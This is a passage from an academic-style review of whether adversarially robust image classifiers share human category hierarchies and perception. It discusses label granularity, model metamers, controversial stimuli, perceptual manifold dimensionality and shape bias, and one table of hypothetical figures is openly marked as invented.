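Networks can learn a good deal of hierarchy without coarse labels or attacks. Huang, Zhen and Liu (2021), in *Semantic Relatedness Emerges in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Designed for Object Recognition*, averaged a standard AlexNet's responses to each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and correlated the averages for every two classes. They compared these similarities with a WordNet measure based on depth in the tree:

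$$\mathrm{Sim}(X,Y) = \frac{2N}{N_1+N_2}$$

Here N₁ and N₂ are the depths of the two classes, and N is the depth of their lowest common ancestor. In a tree whose root, "thing", divides into animals and vehicles, cat and dog are at depth 2 and their lowest common ancestor, "animal", is at depth 1, so their similarity is 2/4 = 0.5. The lowest common ancestor of cat and truck is the root, at depth 0, so their similarity is 0.

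The network's class similarities correlated with WordNet's at 0.56 overall, 0.70 among living things and 0.41 among artefacts. Five other standard networks had nearly the same structure. Shared backgrounds seem to explain little of this structure. When Huang and colleagues trained another AlexNet on images with everything whited out except a box around one object, its class similarities had a correlation of 0.83 with the original network's.

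The broad groups appeared very early in training. After one pass through the images, the correlation with WordNet was already 0.60, although the network classified only 8.9% of test images correctly, compared with 51% at the end of training. The arrangement of 19 broad groups, such as birds and devices, stopped improving after that first pass, while the structure within those groups took about 40 passes to develop. A standard network stopped early would therefore have most of the coarse organisation and little of the fine. Bai and colleagues found class clusters in a pattern close to this in adversarially trained networks and attributed it to robustness, which makes early stopping an especially useful control.

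Fine labels helped create this hierarchy. When Huang and colleagues retrained AlexNet on 19 superclasses, the hierarchy among the original classes became less distinct, and with only two classes (living things and artefacts) it almost disappeared. This is compatible with Mehta and Bonner's findings because the WordNet measure covers every level of the tree, while the human judgements mostly concern the top. Coarse labels may improve the broad arrangement while weakening the finer one.

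Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) report in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* that some fine structure survives training on coarse labels. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five unrelated pairs, such as airplane with dog, and trained a standard ResNet-18 on the five labels. After long training, the network's representations of the images formed five tight clusters, as the theory of neural collapse predicts. But each cluster contained two smaller clusters matching the original classes. A clustering algorithm recovered these classes well enough to train a classifier with over 93% accuracy on the original ten-class test, about the same as training on all ten labels.

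A ResNet-18 trained on the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100 separated some of the subclasses that shared a label but not others. Bicycles and motorcycles overlapped but were separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs and lobsters also overlapped but were separate from the other invertebrates in their superclass. With randomly chosen superclasses, the subclasses were much easier to tell apart.

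Yang and colleagues concluded that similarity in the network's representations agreed well with human judgments of similarity. They based this on two-dimensional maps of the hidden layer, which cannot separate shared meaning from shared appearance, since classes such as bicycles and motorcycles also look alike. The effect depends on the architecture too. On the merged CIFAR-10 classes, they saw the smaller clusters in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG.

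### Combining coarse and fine labels

The advantage of coarse labels alone does not appear in every study. Ahn, Zelinsky and Lupyan (2021), in *Use of superordinate labels yields more robust and human-like visual representations*, trained small networks on 30 everyday ("basic") categories, such as "banana" and "van", that fall into ten superordinate ones, such as "fruit" and "vehicle". Some networks learned only one set of labels, and others learned one set and then the other. The table shows how closely each network's similarities matched those in brain scans of three people:

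| Training labels | Average correlation with brain scans |
|---|---|
| superordinate, then basic | 0.538 |
| basic, then superordinate | 0.503 |
| basic only | 0.496 |
| superordinate only | 0.422 |

The network trained only on coarse labels came last, whereas Mehta and Bonner's coarse networks equalled or beat their fine ones. However, the difference between the two single-label networks was not significant. The study used only three people and 60 photographs, so it could easily have missed or exaggerated an effect. Its "fine" labels were also much coarser than ImageNet's 1,000, which include more than a hundred breeds of dog. Everyday categories might already provide most of the benefit that Mehta and Bonner got from merging classes.

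On odd-one-out trials such as lemon, orange and minivan, the three kinds of network trained with superordinate labels predicted about 90% of people's choices. A network can get this example right by grouping the lemon and orange as fruit.

Ahn and colleagues also altered the test images, though not with adversarial attacks. The network trained on superordinate labels and then basic ones was the most robust overall, especially to noise and blur. When the task was to name the superordinate category, the network trained only on superordinate labels lost accuracy faster with increasing noise than the one trained only on basic labels, even though it had been trained on those categories.

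### Fine labels and resistance to attack

Training on finer labels may also make a standard network harder to attack. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved this for an idealised task. The data form k clusters in d dimensions, with orthogonal centres of length √d. About half the clusters are labelled +1 and the rest −1. They showed that a two-layer network trained on these two labels learns an average of the cluster centres for each label instead of learning to detect each cluster.

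This average is easy to attack. Suppose exactly half the clusters have each label, and take an example at the centre of a +1 cluster. The network in effect adds up how strongly the example matches all the +1 centres and compares the total with that for the −1 centres. At first the totals are d and 0. The attacker subtracts a small amount c of every +1 centre and adds the same amount of every −1 centre:

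$$\rho = c\Big(\sum_{j\in J_-}\mu_j - \sum_{j\in J_+}\mu_j\Big)$$

The first total falls to d − cdk/2, and the second rises to cdk/2. They are equal when c = 1/k, and the perturbation then has length

$$\lVert\rho\rVert = \frac{1}{k}\sqrt{kd} = \sqrt{d/k}$$

With ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, this is about 17.5. The centres are 78.4 apart, so an ideal classifier could withstand perturbations of up to 39.2 at the centres. The averaging network is vulnerable because the attacker can combine a tenth of each of the ten features, and more clusters make the attack easier.

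If the network instead learns a separate label for each cluster, training leads it to detect the clusters individually. Li and colleagues proved that the perturbation needed to change its +1 or −1 answer then grows with √d and no longer shrinks as the number of clusters increases. They also constructed a network that classifies all the clusters almost perfectly but is still easy to attack, so fine labels alone do not guarantee robustness. It also depends on which solution gradient descent finds.

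They tested the idea with standard ResNet-18 networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained one network on ten labels and another on two, then tested both on the two-class task under l2 PGD attacks. The network trained on ten labels was more robust on both datasets, though PGD alone can overestimate robustness. The benefit is probably small compared with that of adversarial training, since the hierarchical attack of Ma and colleagues succeeded on every image against a standard ten-label network at the usual l-infinity budget.

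Some of the advantage could also come from better ordinary recognition. In *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification* (2019), a network trained to separate the animals from the vehicles in CIFAR-10 reached 98.42% accuracy on unaltered images. A network trained on all ten labels reached 99.20% on the same two-way task, making about half as many errors.

Other studies have found the opposite relation between the number of classes and robustness. In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019), networks with standard training became easier to attack as they learned more categories. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports the same result with the number of training images held constant. In both studies, however, adding categories also made the task harder and gave the attacker more wrong answers to aim for.

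*Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (2020) is harder to reconcile with Li and colleagues, because all its networks had the same final task of telling one class from all the rest. Some networks learned the rest as separate classes, and others learned them as a single merged class. Reducing the number of labels from ten to six made little difference, but reducing it to four or two made the networks clearly more robust. One difference between the studies is that the class of interest always kept its own label in the 2020 paper, whereas Li and colleagues merged classes on both sides.

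A moderate number of labels may be enough to make a network robust to ordinary changes in the data. *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (2023) found that networks first trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes were the most robust after retraining for another task, but merging the classes into 232 reduced robustness only slightly. *Nested Learning For Multi-Granular Tasks* (2020) found that adding coarse labels to fine ones can also help, including against adversarial attacks, although the additional labels came with additional training images.

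### Whether robustness and human likeness can move apart

Together, the results of Mehta and Bonner and of Li and colleagues suggest that coarser labels could make a network agree better with people but also make it easier to attack. Robustness and human likeness would then be separate properties.

The two studies also grouped their classes differently. Mehta and Bonner merged 1,000 ImageNet classes into a few meaningful groups, while Li and colleagues divided ten classes into two arbitrary ones. On CIFAR-10 they put the first five classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat and deer) in one group and the other five in the second, and on MNIST they separated odd digits from even ones. Mehta and Bonner's pixel control shows that a poor choice of coarse classes can reduce the match with visual cortex, so the two-label networks might have been less human-like as well as less robust. Neither study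 measured the other's outcome, so nobody knows whether the eight-class networks are easy to attack or how the ten-label networks compare with people.

### An experiment that would separate labels from training

To settle this, researchers would have to train a standard and an adversarially trained network with fine labels, and another such pair with coarse labels, all on the same photographs. No one seems to have published an experiment that does this and compares the class distances with human judgements. Engstrom and colleagues had networks of all four kinds, but their coarse labels covered only some of the photographs used with the fine ones, and they examined reconstructed images instead of distances between classes.

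The important result would be how much adversarial training adds under each set of labels. These correlations with human similarity judgements are invented:

| Labels | Standard | Adversarial | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 classes | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 8 classes | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.01 |

Here adversarial training helps only when the labels are fine, which would suggest that it mostly teaches the broad grouping that coarse labels provide directly. If the robust eight-class network scored 0.55 instead, adversarial training would be adding something that the coarse labels do not.

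Changing the labels also changes the attacks during adversarial training, because with coarse labels an attack succeeds only if it changes the predicted group. A fifth network, trained on fine labels but attacked only across the coarse groups, would show whether the labels or the attacks matter. The experiment would also need random coarse groups of the same sizes, several perturbation budgets, and standard networks with their accuracy reduced to match that of the robust ones.

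Each network should then be tested for agreement with people, both between and within broad categories, and for accuracy on the coarse groups, with and without AutoAttack. For a network trained on fine labels, the attack has to try to change the predicted coarse group, as the hierarchical attacks of Ma and colleagues do. A first version need not use a large network or dataset, because Mehta and Bonner found an effect of labels with an AlexNet-style network and only 10,000 training images.

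## Human judgements of images generated to match or divide robust networks

Ordinary photographs are a weak test of whether a network categorises as people do, because any accurate network gives most of them the same labels as people, whatever it relies on. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) gives the example of a network that separates pets from wild animals by traces of the camera, since owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. Researchers have therefore used networks to generate new images and asked people what they see. Robust networks look more human-like than standard ones when the images are generated from a single network, but the resemblance to people is much weaker when the images are generated to make two robust networks disagree.

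### Model metamers

In colour vision, metamers are physically different lights that look the same to people. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activations in a network as a particular photograph, even if people see no resemblance between the two. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, generated such images and tested whether people could recognise them. Their method resembles Engstrom and colleagues' reconstruction from representations, but it always starts from noise and can use any stage of the network. Over 24,000 steps, it changes the pixels to reduce

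$$\frac{\lVert A-A'\rVert}{\lVert A\rVert}$$

where A stands for the activations that the photograph produces at the chosen stage, and A′ for those of the generated image. Feather and colleagues kept an image only if its activations matched the photograph's far better than those of random pairs of training images match each other, and if the network gave it the photograph's label. A network that ignores only what people ignore should produce metamers that people put in the same category as the photograph.

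The experiments used 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 everyday categories such as bear, boat and oven. About 20 people took part in each experiment. An image appeared for 300 milliseconds, followed by a patch of noise, and the person picked one of 16 icons. For ten standard networks, people recognised fewer metamers from each later stage, and did little better than guessing at the last stages.

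Adversarial training made the metamers of all five robust networks in the main test significantly more recognisable to people. Training on random perturbations of the same size did not. Adding a rule that favours smooth images made a standard network's metamers more recognisable, but not as much as adversarial training did. Training on stylised pictures, which makes a network rely more on shape, did not help. People still recognised late-stage metamers from adversarially trained networks less often than photographs.

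The 16 categories are broad enough that people could often choose the right one after making out very little of an image. Someone who could tell only that it showed a four-legged animal would choose among four icons (bear, cat, dog and elephant) and be right 25% of the time, compared with 6.25% for a guess among all 16. Better recognition could therefore mean that the robust networks preserve the differences between animals and ovens but not those between cats and dogs.

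More robust networks did not reliably produce more recognisable metamers. Across 26 standard and robust networks, robustness and recognisability were correlated at 0.73, but this mostly reflected the difference between the standard and robust groups. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust. One smoothed its signals before reducing their resolution, and the other began with a layer modelled on the primary visual cortex. People recognised far more metamers from the first. Feather and colleagues concluded that something about adversarial training other than robustness itself makes metamers more recognisable.

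They then showed each network's metamers to other networks. Most metamers from the late stages of a standard network were as unrecognisable to other networks as they were to people, while those from adversarially trained networks were easier for other networks to recognise. This suggests that adversarial training removes some of the quirks specific to one network. Removing them would make a network more like both people and other networks, so it could become more like people without learning human categories.

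### Perturbations that change people's answers

A second kind of experiment starts from a photograph and uses a network to change what people see in it. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used one standard ResNet-50 and three adversarially trained with l2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10, on the nine animal classes of Restricted ImageNet. Some perturbations only had to make the network misclassify the image, while others had to produce a particular class, such as turning a dog into a crab. Perturbations in the main comparison had l2 norms of up to 30, or about 20 per pixel value on the 0 to 255 scale if spread evenly. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and random perturbations of size 30 do not stop people from recognising the object.

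The 119 participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose among the nine animals. The results at a budget of 30 were clear:

- Perturbations from the standard network had almost no effect on people.
- With the robust network trained at a budget of 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the animal in the original photograph.
- When this network aimed at a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, against about 11% by chance. Mixing in a photograph of the target animal, within the same budget, had no such effect.

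The targeted perturbations also worked on other photographs of the same animals (51%), on arbitrary photographs from the internet (55%) and on pure noise (70%), although the images made from noise were often unconvincing for some animals. The perturbations had to be about twice as large for people as for a second robust network to change answers equally often.

These results support the claim more strongly than the early gradient pictures do, because people named the target class without knowing what it was. But they don't show that robust networks and people have the same boundary between two classes, since a perturbation can move an image far enough to cross both boundaries even if they are some distance apart. The experiment also doesn't test the division between animals and vehicles, because Restricted ImageNet has only animals.

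An intermediate training budget again worked best. The network trained at a budget of 3 was more effective at changing people's answers than the one trained at 1, and more effective than the one trained at 10, at least when the aim was only to disrupt them. Srinivas and colleagues found a similar peak in gradient quality, and the result fits the warning from Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues that a network can be made too robust.

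### Robust networks as measures of similarity

People can judge how similar two pictures are without naming what they show. In a common test, they see a reference picture and two others, and choose which of the two is more like the reference. Researchers can run the same test on a network by comparing its representations of the three pictures. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, did this with CLIP and with DINO, a vision network that learns without labels, before and after adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet at 4/255.

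They used two ways of fine-tuning. TeCoA is ordinary adversarial training with class labels. FARE uses no labels and only requires the representation φ of an attacked image to stay close to the original network's representation of the unaltered image:

$$\min_{\phi}\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\; \lVert \phi_{\text{orig}}(x)-\phi(x+\delta)\rVert_2^2$$

These are the shares of human choices that each network predicted on NIGHTS, a set of generated pictures that vary in features such as pose, colour, shape and the number of objects:

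| Image network | Original | Robust, FARE | Robust, TeCoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 81.7% | 87.2% | 89.1% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 85.1% | 91.1% | 91.0% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 85.1% | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| CLIP, ConvNeXt-B | 87.2% | 90.6% | 92.3% |
| DINO, ViT-B/16 | 90.2% | 90.9% | not tested |

On BAPPS, a dataset of small image patches with various distortions, the gains ranged from 2.9 to 8.4 points. The robust versions of CLIP improved on both tests even though they classified ordinary images less accurately than before, so lower accuracy does not always make a network less human-like.

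The FARE results rule out two other explanations for the gain. It cannot come from ImageNet's labels, because FARE does not use them. It also cannot come from additional training on ImageNet's photographs alone. The network begins as an exact copy of the original, so without attacks FARE's loss would be zero and there would be nothing to learn.

Most of the advantage on NIGHTS disappeared once Croce and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on human judgements from that dataset. The original ConvNeXt-B version of CLIP then reached 95.4%, and the robust versions reached 95.3% and 95.0%. No robust version led by more than 1.2 points in any architecture. The original networks evidently already contained most of the necessary information, and adversarial training had made it more prominent. On BAPPS, the robust versions still led by 2.0 to 3.7 points.

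Croce and colleagues suggest that the robust features are more closely related to high-level concepts, but their test results can be explained without this. Choosing between two poses of a dog depends on visual resemblance, and a network could do it well without grouping dogs with cats.

### Images on which two robust classifiers disagree

Researchers use metamers and targeted perturbations to test whether people respond to the same things as a single network. Golan and colleagues proposed a more demanding method, which is to look for images a network might get wrong by using controversial stimuli, images that two networks assign to different classes. Whatever class a person chooses, at least one of the networks must have assigned a different one.

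In November 2026, Reznik and colleagues applied the method to four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers: ResNet-101, ConvNeXt-L, ViT-B and Swin-L. To avoid images that look like noise, they searched among the pictures that BigGAN can produce. BigGAN is a network that generates ImageNet-like images from 128 random numbers and a class label. The search worked as follows:

1. Choose two classifiers and give each a different target, such as "lion" for the first and "garbage truck" for the second.
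2. Describe a candidate image by 130 numbers. The first 128 are BigGAN's random input, and the other two set the proportions in which it mixes the two classes.
3. Generate 22 candidates and score each image x by the loss

$$L(x) = -\log f_1(A\,|\,x) - \log f_2(B\,|\,x)$$

where f₁(A|x) is the probability that the first classifier gives to its target A, and f₂(B|x) the probability that the second gives to its target B.

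4. Shift the search towards the candidates with the lowest loss, generate 22 more, and repeat for up to 500 rounds.

If the first classifier gives "lion" a probability of 0.9 and the second gives "garbage truck" 0.8, the loss is 0.11 + 0.22 = 0.33. If the second gives "garbage truck" only 0.05, the loss is 3.10. The loss is close to zero only when both classifiers give their own targets a probability near 1. The search method, an evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES, uses only the scores, so obscured gradients cannot affect it.

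The four classifiers form six pairs, and the eight classes form 56 ordered pairs of targets. For each combination of classifier pair and target pair, Reznik and colleagues ran the search at least eight times and kept the three images with the strongest disagreement, which gave 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 images. Sixty people then judged 168 images each, so every image received ten judgements. For each image, they chose between the two target labels, with no time limit, and reported whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

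The table shows how well the classifiers and other people predicted an individual person's choices:

| Predictor | Images | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| the four classifiers | made to divide that classifier from another | 48.6–51.3% |
| the four classifiers | made with the other three classifiers | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 other robust classifiers | all 1,008 | 60.7–73.2%, average 67.3% |
| one other person | all 1,008 | 81.3% |
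| majority of nine other people | made to divide a given classifier from another | 85.0–86.8% |

In the first row, no classifier did significantly better than chance. Confusing images weren't the reason, because even when all ten people agreed on an image, the four classifiers predicted their choice only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. On judgements that people marked as certain, the classifiers predicted the person's choice 48.0% to 52.6% of the time, while the majority choice of the other people predicted it about 93% of the time.

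A second score gave more weight to images on which a person and a classifier were both confident. It ranges from −1 to 1, and zero means no relation. ResNet-101 scored 0.10 and ConvNeXt-L 0.15, both significantly above zero. The scores for the two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-L, did not differ significantly from zero.

### Whether selecting for disagreement explains the result

The scores are near chance partly because of the design. The two classifiers in a pair give opposite answers on every image, so exactly one of them matches any given person. The four classifiers' scores must therefore average 50%, as they do.

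However, the design does not force any one classifier to score 50%. If one had scored 86%, the other three would have averaged 38%. Reznik and colleagues checked this by simulating people whose choices followed one classifier's probabilities, with as much variation between individuals as real people showed. That classifier then predicted 85.5% to 87.9% of the simulated choices on the images made to divide it from another. None of the four classifiers came close to this with real people's choices, so none has boundaries that match people's.

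But the scores are a poor guide to how often a classifier and people disagree. Two classifiers could each disagree with people on 1% of the images BigGAN can produce, and never on the same ones. They would then disagree with each other on 2% of images, and each would match people on half of those. If a search selected only those images, both classifiers would score at chance, although each agrees with people on 99% of all images.

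The 17 other classifiers provide a better test, because the search never used their answers. Reznik and colleagues took them from the top of the RobustBench leaderboard and left out close relatives of the four classifiers in the search. Their average agreement with individual people was 67.3%, 14 percentage points below the agreement between two people, and the best of them reached only 73.2%. Selection therefore explains why the first row of the table is so close to 50%, but not why these 17 classifiers also agree with people less than people agree with each other.

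The 14-point gap may still be larger than it would be on images chosen without regard to any classifier. Some of the 17 classifiers have architectures similar to those of the four, and many probably share training data and methods with them, so they may make some of the same mistakes. Images chosen because one of the four had made a mistake would then also be harder than usual for the 17. The gap is therefore better evidence that robust classifiers and people draw different boundaries than it is of how much those boundaries differ.

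The 17 classifiers agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time, about as often as they agreed with people, so robust training had not led them to sort these images in a common way. This fits Feather and colleagues' finding that much of the difference between networks and people is specific to each network. ResNet-101 was the least robust of the original four classifiers and Swin-L the most, yet ResNet-101 agreed with people significantly more often than Swin-L did on images made with other classifiers.

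Robustness might not carry over to such images because adversarial training constrains a network's outputs only within a small distance of its training images. BigGAN's images can be far from all of these, where the training does not directly constrain the boundaries between classes.

### Robust networks against standard ones

Because Reznik and colleagues tested no standard networks, 67.3% could be a large improvement on standard training or no improvement at all. The best evidence on this point is older and comes from smaller images. In 2019, Golan and colleagues generated controversial images for seven CIFAR-10 classifiers, including two adversarially trained ones. They started from noise and changed the pixels directly to raise the score

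$$\min\{\,p_1(a),\; 1-p_1(b),\; p_2(b),\; 1-p_2(a)\,\}$$

When a is "cat" and b is "horse", this is high only if the first classifier detects a cat and no horse, and the second detects a horse and no cat.

People usually saw no object in the images when the search paired two standard classifiers. When it paired a standard classifier with a robust one, they tended to see the robust classifier's target. Images from the search that paired the two robust classifiers were also often unrecognisable.

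Sixty people rated how likely each image was to contain each of the ten classes. Thirty people judged one set of images and 30 judged another, each with 420 controversial images and 60 ordinary photographs. The two robust classifiers predicted these ratings better than the standard ones did. JEM, a hybrid model that learns both to classify images and to estimate how probable an image is, did better still. No model predicted people's ratings as well as other people's ratings did. On the controversial images alone, JEM and the robust classifiers did not differ significantly, and on the ordinary photographs a standard network first trained on ImageNet did best.

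In the same study's test with handwritten digits, a network adversarially trained with an l2 budget came fourth of nine models, while one trained with an l-infinity budget did significantly worse.

People prefer the robust classifier to a standard one because most of what they can see in the finished image was put there to get the robust classifier's label. The search has to get the intended label from both classifiers with a single image. A faint pattern, invisible to people, is enough for a standard classifier to detect a horse, but a robust one detects a cat only after a large change. This is a real advantage of robust networks, since the changes they respond to have to be large enough for people to see. But the visible pattern only has to look more like a cat than like nothing, so this comparison is a much easier test than one between two robust classifiers.

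Together, the 2019 and 2026 experiments suggest that adversarial training brings a network's judgements closer to people's, and that without it the two are very different. Researchers could measure the size of this change on ImageNet by running standard versions of the 17 classifiers on the 1,008 images, for which human judgements already exist.

### Disagreements between animals and vehicles

Reznik and colleagues used classes that include four animals (indigo bird, tailed frog, golden retriever and lion) and four vehicles (container ship, garbage truck, race car and military plane), so their images can show whether robust classifiers ever disagree about the broadest distinction in the label hierarchy.

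The classifiers sometimes disagreed about whether an image showed an animal or a vehicle. Of the 56 ordered pairs of targets, 32 set an animal against a vehicle, which accounts for 576 of the 1,008 images. On each of these 576 images, one classifier preferred the animal and the other the vehicle, so whichever label a person chose, one classifier had preferred the other category. Disagreements between classifiers were not hard to find, since the first eight runs per combination supplied 991 of the 1,008 images.

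Robust networks may keep animals and vehicles apart near ordinary photographs and still confuse them elsewhere. This could explain the apparent conflict with the attacks of Tian and colleagues, which almost never made a robust network classify a dog as a truck. An attack within the usual budget stays very close to a photograph, while BigGAN can produce an image far from any photograph.

The design makes these disagreements less dramatic than they sound. A classifier only had to score its target above the other label, so a third class may sometimes have scored highest among all 1,000. Each BigGAN search also started with an equal mixture of the two classes, so an image may contain features of both a lion and a garbage truck.

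If robust networks share the human hierarchy, they should predict people's choices better when the choice is between an animal and a vehicle, such as a lion and a garbage truck, than when it is between two animals, such as a lion and a golden retriever. This is the more important comparison, but Reznik and colleagues did not report agreement separately for the two kinds of pair. They have released the judgements, so anyone could check.

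### How many images a network confidently calls a cat

A network can also differ from people in the range of images it assigns to a class. Salvatore and colleagues define a class's "perceptual manifold" as the set of images that a network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. Measured by the participation ratio, this set has about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions for a standard CIFAR-10 network, whereas photographs of one class have about 10.

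A second measure uses the distances between neighbouring samples. For each sample, divide the distance to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest. In a set with d dimensions, the share of samples for which this ratio exceeds μ is

$$\mu^{-d}$$

On a line, half the samples have a second-nearest neighbour more than twice as far away as the nearest. In ten dimensions, only one in 1,024 does. Estimating dimension from this ratio of distances gives about 20 for photographs. For the standard network it gives only a minimum of 500, because reliable estimates in many dimensions would require an impossibly large number of samples.

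The number of dimensions matters because the size of a set grows exponentially with it. If images can take ten distinguishable values along each dimension, a set with 10 dimensions contains 10¹⁰ images and one with 3,060 contains 10³⁰⁶⁰. Almost all the images that the network classifies as cats with high confidence would then be ones that no person would call a cat.

It also suggests why adversarial examples exist. Take two random images whose pixel values lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The expected squared difference between them is 1/6 for each value. If one of them can move freely in d of the D dimensions, it can remove the difference in those, and the remaining squared distance is

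$$\frac{D-d}{6}$$

With D = 3,072, this squared distance is about 509 for a set with 20 dimensions but only 2 for one with 3,060. Salvatore and colleagues add a term to account for the limited extent of real sets of images. In actual networks, the squared distance from random noise to the nearest confident example they found also rose as the number of dimensions fell, from near zero to about 600. Starting from photographs gave slightly smaller distances but the same trend. Every photograph of a dog therefore lies close to the "cat" set when that set fills nearly the whole space.

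Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy clearly had fewer dimensions. But by the same rough count, the 250 or so that remain in the most robust ones still allow 10²⁴⁰ times as many images as a set with 10 dimensions. The table gives the participation ratios for the four networks whose samples Salvatore and colleagues compare most closely:

| Robust accuracy | Participation ratio | Classes with recognisable samples |
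|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 3,060 | none |
| 43% | from 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | none |
| 60% | 307 for dog, 289 for horse | dog, horse |
| 71% | 140 for horse, 133 for dog, 80 for deer | horse, dog, deer |

The result also holds for larger images. For a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the sets had more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for photographs. The number again fell as robustness increased. With CLIP, samples matching "a photo of a bedroom" had as many dimensions as samples matching a string of random letters, and both looked like noise.

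One could object that the figure of 10 comes from photographs, not from people. People also recognise cats in drawings and in noisy pictures, so the human set must be larger than the set of photographs. Noise alone would not close the gap, however. Suppose the photographs of a class vary in ten dimensions with a variance of 19 in each, which is realistic for CIFAR-10. Adding strong noise, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for every pixel value, gives

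$$\frac{(190 + 3072\times 0.04)^2}{10\times 19.04^2 + 3062\times 0.04^2} \approx 27$$

Drawings and other styles would raise the number further, but nobody has measured by how much.

Some of the fall in dimension could come from using the same 90% confidence threshold for both kinds of network. That threshold selects unusually extreme images for a robust network but not for a standard one. Standard networks are often at least 95% confident about ordinary test photographs, while robust ones are typically only 60% to 70% confident about those they classify correctly.

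The recognisable classes offer little support for a human hierarchy. They include dog, horse and deer, which could suggest that the networks have learned what four-legged mammals have in common, but they don't include cat or any vehicle. In the network with 43% robust accuracy, frog has the highest ratio and dog the lowest, though both are animals. Salvatore and colleagues judged by eye which samples were recognisable. Asking people to choose among the ten classes, as Feather and colleagues did, would show whether samples that don't look like a cat at least look like an animal.

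## Shape preference, spatial frequency and brain recordings as other accounts of the resemblance

A robust network might classify objects by outline instead of texture, or by coarse detail instead of fine. Either tendency could make its gradients follow visible edges and its answers more like people's. Either could also place cats near dogs, since both have four legs and pointed ears, even if the network has learned nothing about animals beyond their appearance. If simple properties like these explain the resemblance, researchers should be able to produce it without adversarial training.

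### Shape against texture

The usual test of shape preference uses cue-conflict images, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2018. Each image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. People nearly always answer "cat", while standard networks tend to answer "elephant". Shape bias is the share of shape answers among the answers that match either cue:

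$$B_{\text{shape}} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}}$$

If a network gives the shape answer for 20 of 100 images, the texture answer for 60 and some other answer for the rest, its shape bias is 20/80, or 0.25. The other answers don't count, so a network that recognises very little can still have a high shape bias.

*What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues, 2019) tested networks on photographs whose textures had been replaced by style transfer. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified 11.1% of them correctly, compared with 6.9% for a standard ResNet-50, although the standard network was more accurate on ordinary photographs.

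Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training*, found the same shift towards shape in several architectures and with both l2 and l-infinity budgets. The table gives some of their results for networks trained on ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255 for the robust ones. The cue-conflict column shows the share of all images that received the shape answer, and the other columns show accuracy:

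| Observer | Cue conflict | Silhouettes | Edges only | Sketches | Altered contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 17.4% | 48.1% | 23.8% | 61.3% | 83.6% |
| ResNet-50, robust | 43.1% | 58.8% | 25.6% | 60.5% | 29.3% |
| WideResNet-50-2, standard | 18.3% | 56.9% | 28.8% | 64.1% | 82.4% |
| WideResNet-50-2, robust | 44.9% | 63.8% | 30.6% | 61.9% | 33.1% |
| XCiT-S12 (a transformer), standard | 25.6% | 61.9% | 37.5% | 71.1% | 98.9% |
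| XCiT-S12, robust | 46.8% | 63.8% | 31.9% | 70.8% | 47.6% |
| people | 77.6% | 75.3% | 87.1% | 91.6% | 66.1% |

Adversarial training more than doubled the share of shape answers in the two ResNets. But it barely helped them recognise objects from edges alone, and all three robust networks did slightly worse on sketches. People find both easy. Adversarial training may therefore weaken the network's response to texture more than it improves its recognition of shape. When an image shows a cat with elephant skin, a network that no longer responds to the skin can only use the cat's outline to classify it.

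The robust networks' errors became more like people's. Averaged over 17 kinds of altered image, error consistency with people rose from 0.18 to 0.25 for ResNet-50 and from 0.20 to 0.24 for the transformer. ResNet-50's average accuracy on these images hardly changed (54.5% and 53.1%), which makes this comparison fairer than most. But the average includes large differences, such as the collapse on images with altered contrast. Qian and colleagues also found that averaging the probabilities of related ImageNet classes, a common way to obtain answers in 16 broad categories, can bias those answers and distort error consistency.

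### Spatial frequency

Spatial frequency measures how often brightness alternates between light and dark over a given distance in an image. A clear sky contains mostly low frequencies, while fur adds high ones. Gavrikov and colleagues proposed that attacks on standard networks exploit high frequencies, so adversarial training teaches a network to rely on them less. Because textures depend on high frequencies and overall shapes on low ones, the network would favour shape.

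The first half of this explanation fits their results. When they removed the low frequencies from images, the transformer's accuracy was 69.8% with standard training but 37.0% with adversarial training. The second half has weaker support. On images with only low frequencies, adversarial training changed ResNet-50's accuracy by less than 1.5 points, up or down depending on the norm. Itazuri and colleagues also found that blurring photographs lowered the accuracy of standard and robust networks by about the same amount. The robust network gained an advantage only with a median filter, which removes weak edges but keeps strong ones. Gavrikov and colleagues acknowledged that frequency does not explain everything.

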